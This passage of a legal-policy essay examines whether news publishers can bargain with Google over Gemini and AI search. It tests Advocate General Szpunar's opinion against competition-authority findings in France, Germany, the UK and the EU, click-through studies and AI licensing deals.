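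German publishers have tried bargaining both together and alone. In 2014 many of them demanded payment through a collecting society for the short previews in Google's results. Joining together didn't help much, because Google could do without the previews. It prepared to drop them instead of paying, and most of the publishers gave it a free licence. Axel Springer held out for four of its websites, but gave in after about two weeks. It reported that traffic from Google's search results had fallen by nearly 40% and traffic from Google News by nearly 80%.

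The €8 million is therefore the most doubtful figure in the example. Google reported in 2025 that it had removed European news from the search results of 1% of users in eight countries and found no measurable effect on its advertising revenue. Google had an obvious interest in that result. A search engine without news also still has plenty of other results to show, whereas a chatbot that cannot answer questions about an election may lose its users' trust in a way that advertising revenue doesn't capture. This possible loss of trust is the best argument for Szpunar's first premise, but nobody seems to have measured it.

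### What the competition authorities found

Schrepel says that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain. The French case supports this most clearly. After France introduced the press publishers' right in 2019, Google announced that it would show previews of articles only if publishers let it do so for free, and most agreed. In April 2020 the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition authority, held that this was likely to be an abuse of a dominant position and ordered Google to negotiate in good faith. In its data on 32 press titles, search engines supplied between 26% and 90% of the traffic that came from other sites. Publishers that held an exclusive right but licensed it for free seem to have been in much the same position as the lone newspaper in the example.

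The authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 for disobeying the order, and accepted commitments from it in 2022. In March 2024 it fined Google another €250 million for breaking some of them. One finding concerned Bard, since renamed Gemini. Until Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, publishers could not keep their content out of Bard without affecting how it appeared in other Google services. The authority thought this made it harder for them to negotiate payment. This official finding makes the same argument as Schrepel and covers the first months of Like Company's claim. It also implies that a separate control makes a difference to negotiations, which helps Google for the later months.

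The French dispute has since moved on to AI Overviews. *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a press association asked the competition authority in August to make Google pay for AI Overviews, after a ruling against Meta in July.

The German and Spanish cases, neither of which began with a chatbot, provide less evidence. The German authority, the Bundeskartellamt, examined Google News Showcase, a programme under which Google pays publishers for selected articles. It closed the case in December 2022 after Google changed its terms and confirmed that taking part did not affect a publisher's search ranking. The Spanish authority, the CNMC, opened a case in March 2023 into whether Google had imposed unfair terms on Spanish publishers, but opening a case is not a finding that it had.

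The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest on AI. On 3 June 2026, it ordered Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). One purpose, according to its *Publisher CR Notice*, is to stop Google "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI services alongside its search engine. Two weeks later, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliged Google to rank ordinary results on objective and non-discriminatory criteria, which should make it harder for Google to punish a publisher for refusing.

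These orders give a British publisher a better alternative to a deal with Google, but they don't set a price. In January the CMA said it would wait twelve months before deciding whether publishers needed help to get fair terms, according to its *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026). Decision Marketing's *CMA forces Google to give publishers greater control* reports that the CMA may now act sooner. Another part of the order gives publishers figures on how their content performs in AI answers. The Sling, a competition policy site, fairly objects that a publisher with these figures knows more about its disadvantage but has no better alternative to a deal as a result.

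Letting publishers opt out page by page could help them more. Google told the CMA that it could offer this but would need nine months to build it, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*. A newspaper could then withhold only its exclusives, which Google couldn't get from another newspaper until somebody else picked up the story.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 9 December 2025, nearly eleven months before the opinion. According to its *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, the Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers or gives itself privileged access to their content. ITdaily's *EU investigates Google’s use of online content for AI practices* reports the Commission's concern that refusing is not viable for many publishers because they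 depend too heavily on search traffic. It adds that opening the case does not prejudge the outcome.

Schrepel says the Commission is investigating the same conduct that the opinion addresses. That is slightly too broad, since the Commission is looking at AI Overviews, AI Mode and YouTube, while the Hungarian court asked about a chatbot. Both cases raise the question of whether a publisher can realistically refuse Google.

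The Commission has not announced a decision. In a questionnaire over the summer, it asked publishers whether they would use Google's new opt-out for AI search and what would persuade them to, according to Pixel Magazine's *Bruxelas quer saber se o “opt-out” de IA da Google é fachada* (2026). Google says the opt-out does not affect the ranking of ordinary links. Pixel Magazine points out that AI answers now occupy the top of the page, so a publisher could keep its rank and still appear where few people look.

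On 29 October, five French publishing organisations added a complaint to the Commission's file. In their public statement, they said that publishers depend heavily on Google's search engine, but they gave no traffic figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). Both the publishers and Szpunar would benefit from better evidence.

### What Szpunar said about Meta

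Szpunar's own earlier Opinion is evidence against point 235. In July 2025, advising on Meta's challenge to the Italian law on fair compensation, he described a market with "a strong imbalance between platforms and publishers", in the words of the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release. He also said that a right merely to refuse unpaid use could have hurt publishers more than platforms. Sixteen months later, in the Gemini Opinion, he relied mainly on a right to refuse to conclude that publishers are in a strong position.

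The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view of publishers' weakness in May 2026. It wrote in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026) that publishers are in "a weaker negotiating position" because only the online services know how much revenue the articles bring in. The court also accepted Italy's ban on making a publisher less visible during negotiations, since it prevents the service from pressuring the publisher. In the European Publishers Council's *EPC Welcomes Landmark CJEU Ruling Protecting Publishers' Rights Against Tech Giants* (2026), its chairman, Christian Van Thillo, says the ruling "recognises the economic reality" that publishers cannot negotiate with dominant platforms on equal terms without such help.

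Szpunar could reply that the services differ. A link on Facebook sends readers to the newspaper, so a newspaper that refuses to appear there loses those readers. A chatbot that answers the question itself may send hardly any, so the newspaper may lose little by refusing. This is a reasonable defence of point 235 for most chatbot companies, but a weaker one for Google, which also runs the search engine. It also doesn't address the judges' point about information, because a newspaper negotiating over Gemini knows no more about Google's revenue than an Italian newspaper knows about Meta's.

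### Whether answers help the press

The defence is also hard to reconcile with another of Szpunar's premises. According to Schrepel's summary of point 233, Szpunar says chatbot answers may foster "synergy rather than substitution" with the press. For example, a reader might learn from Gemini that the village ferry is closing and then open the local paper to find out why.

Chatbot answers surely send readers to newspapers sometimes. But the more they do, the more a newspaper loses by blocking the chatbot, and the weaker its bargaining position becomes. If answers mostly replace articles, a newspaper loses less by refusing, but the harm publishers complain of is real. Szpunar can be right on both points only if answers send readers to newspapers that can still easily do without that traffic, which might be true of a large national title with loyal subscribers.

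The available evidence points towards substitution, at least in search. The Pew Research Center in the US tracked the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a link in the summary in 1%. Without a summary, the figure for ordinary results was 15%. Google disputed the method, and summaries may appear mainly for questions that need no further reading. The study also covered all kinds of searches, not just news, and looked at summaries in search rather than the Gemini app. But it measured behaviour, and the opinion offers no such evidence for synergy.

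### Who gets paid

The most practical reply to Schrepel is that AI companies do pay for news. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and in January 2025 the Associated Press agreed to supply Gemini with a feed of current news. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* agrees with Szpunar on the principle, arguing that AI systems depend on a continuous supply of good human writing and that publishers have more bargaining power than they tend to use.

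The pattern of deals shows which publishers have bargaining power. *AI, press and licensing* (2024), by the media research firm Enders Analysis, found that the large publishers were the ones pursuing deals and that not all publishers would see a substantial return. Enders thought publishers' position was strongest for up-to-date material. That supports Szpunar in one respect, because retrieval is mostly about fresh news. But a news agency or a large newspaper group is much harder to replace than one website about Lake Balaton.

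Digiday reports that Google told British lawmakers it is willing to pay for access but not for training, and that it would not treat AI Overviews as a use of journalism it should pay for. A company has reason to pay for access to material it cannot get otherwise, such as a live feed or a closed archive. A publisher whose pages are open to Google's crawler has little access left to sell. The deals are therefore compatible with Schrepel's argument, since most are with publishers that could withhold something the AI company wants.

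### Whether copyright law has to fix this

Szpunar could also say that bargaining power is outside the question he was asked. The Hungarian court asked what an exclusive right covers, and judges cannot expand a publisher's rights just because its customer is powerful. A broader right would also apply to start-ups with no market power, which would then have to pay for a problem that Google created.

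This is a good reason to keep the legal test as it is. Whether a chatbot may repeat facts depends on the directive, and nothing in Schrepel's article changes that. But Szpunar himself used a claim about bargaining power to argue that his interpretation was fair, so he cannot treat evidence about the market as irrelevant. The judges could adopt his test and leave out point 235.

Competition law may not solve the whole problem. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, lists situations in which AI summaries may take traffic from publishers but antitrust law offers publishers little or no help. One is where Google offers the summaries as a standalone service instead of building them into search, which describes the Gemini app fairly well. Another is where Google uses articles from selected publishers under agreements with only part of the industry. If a small publisher is left out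 of such agreements, copyright law might let Gemini repeat the facts it reports, and competition law might not require Google to buy its articles.
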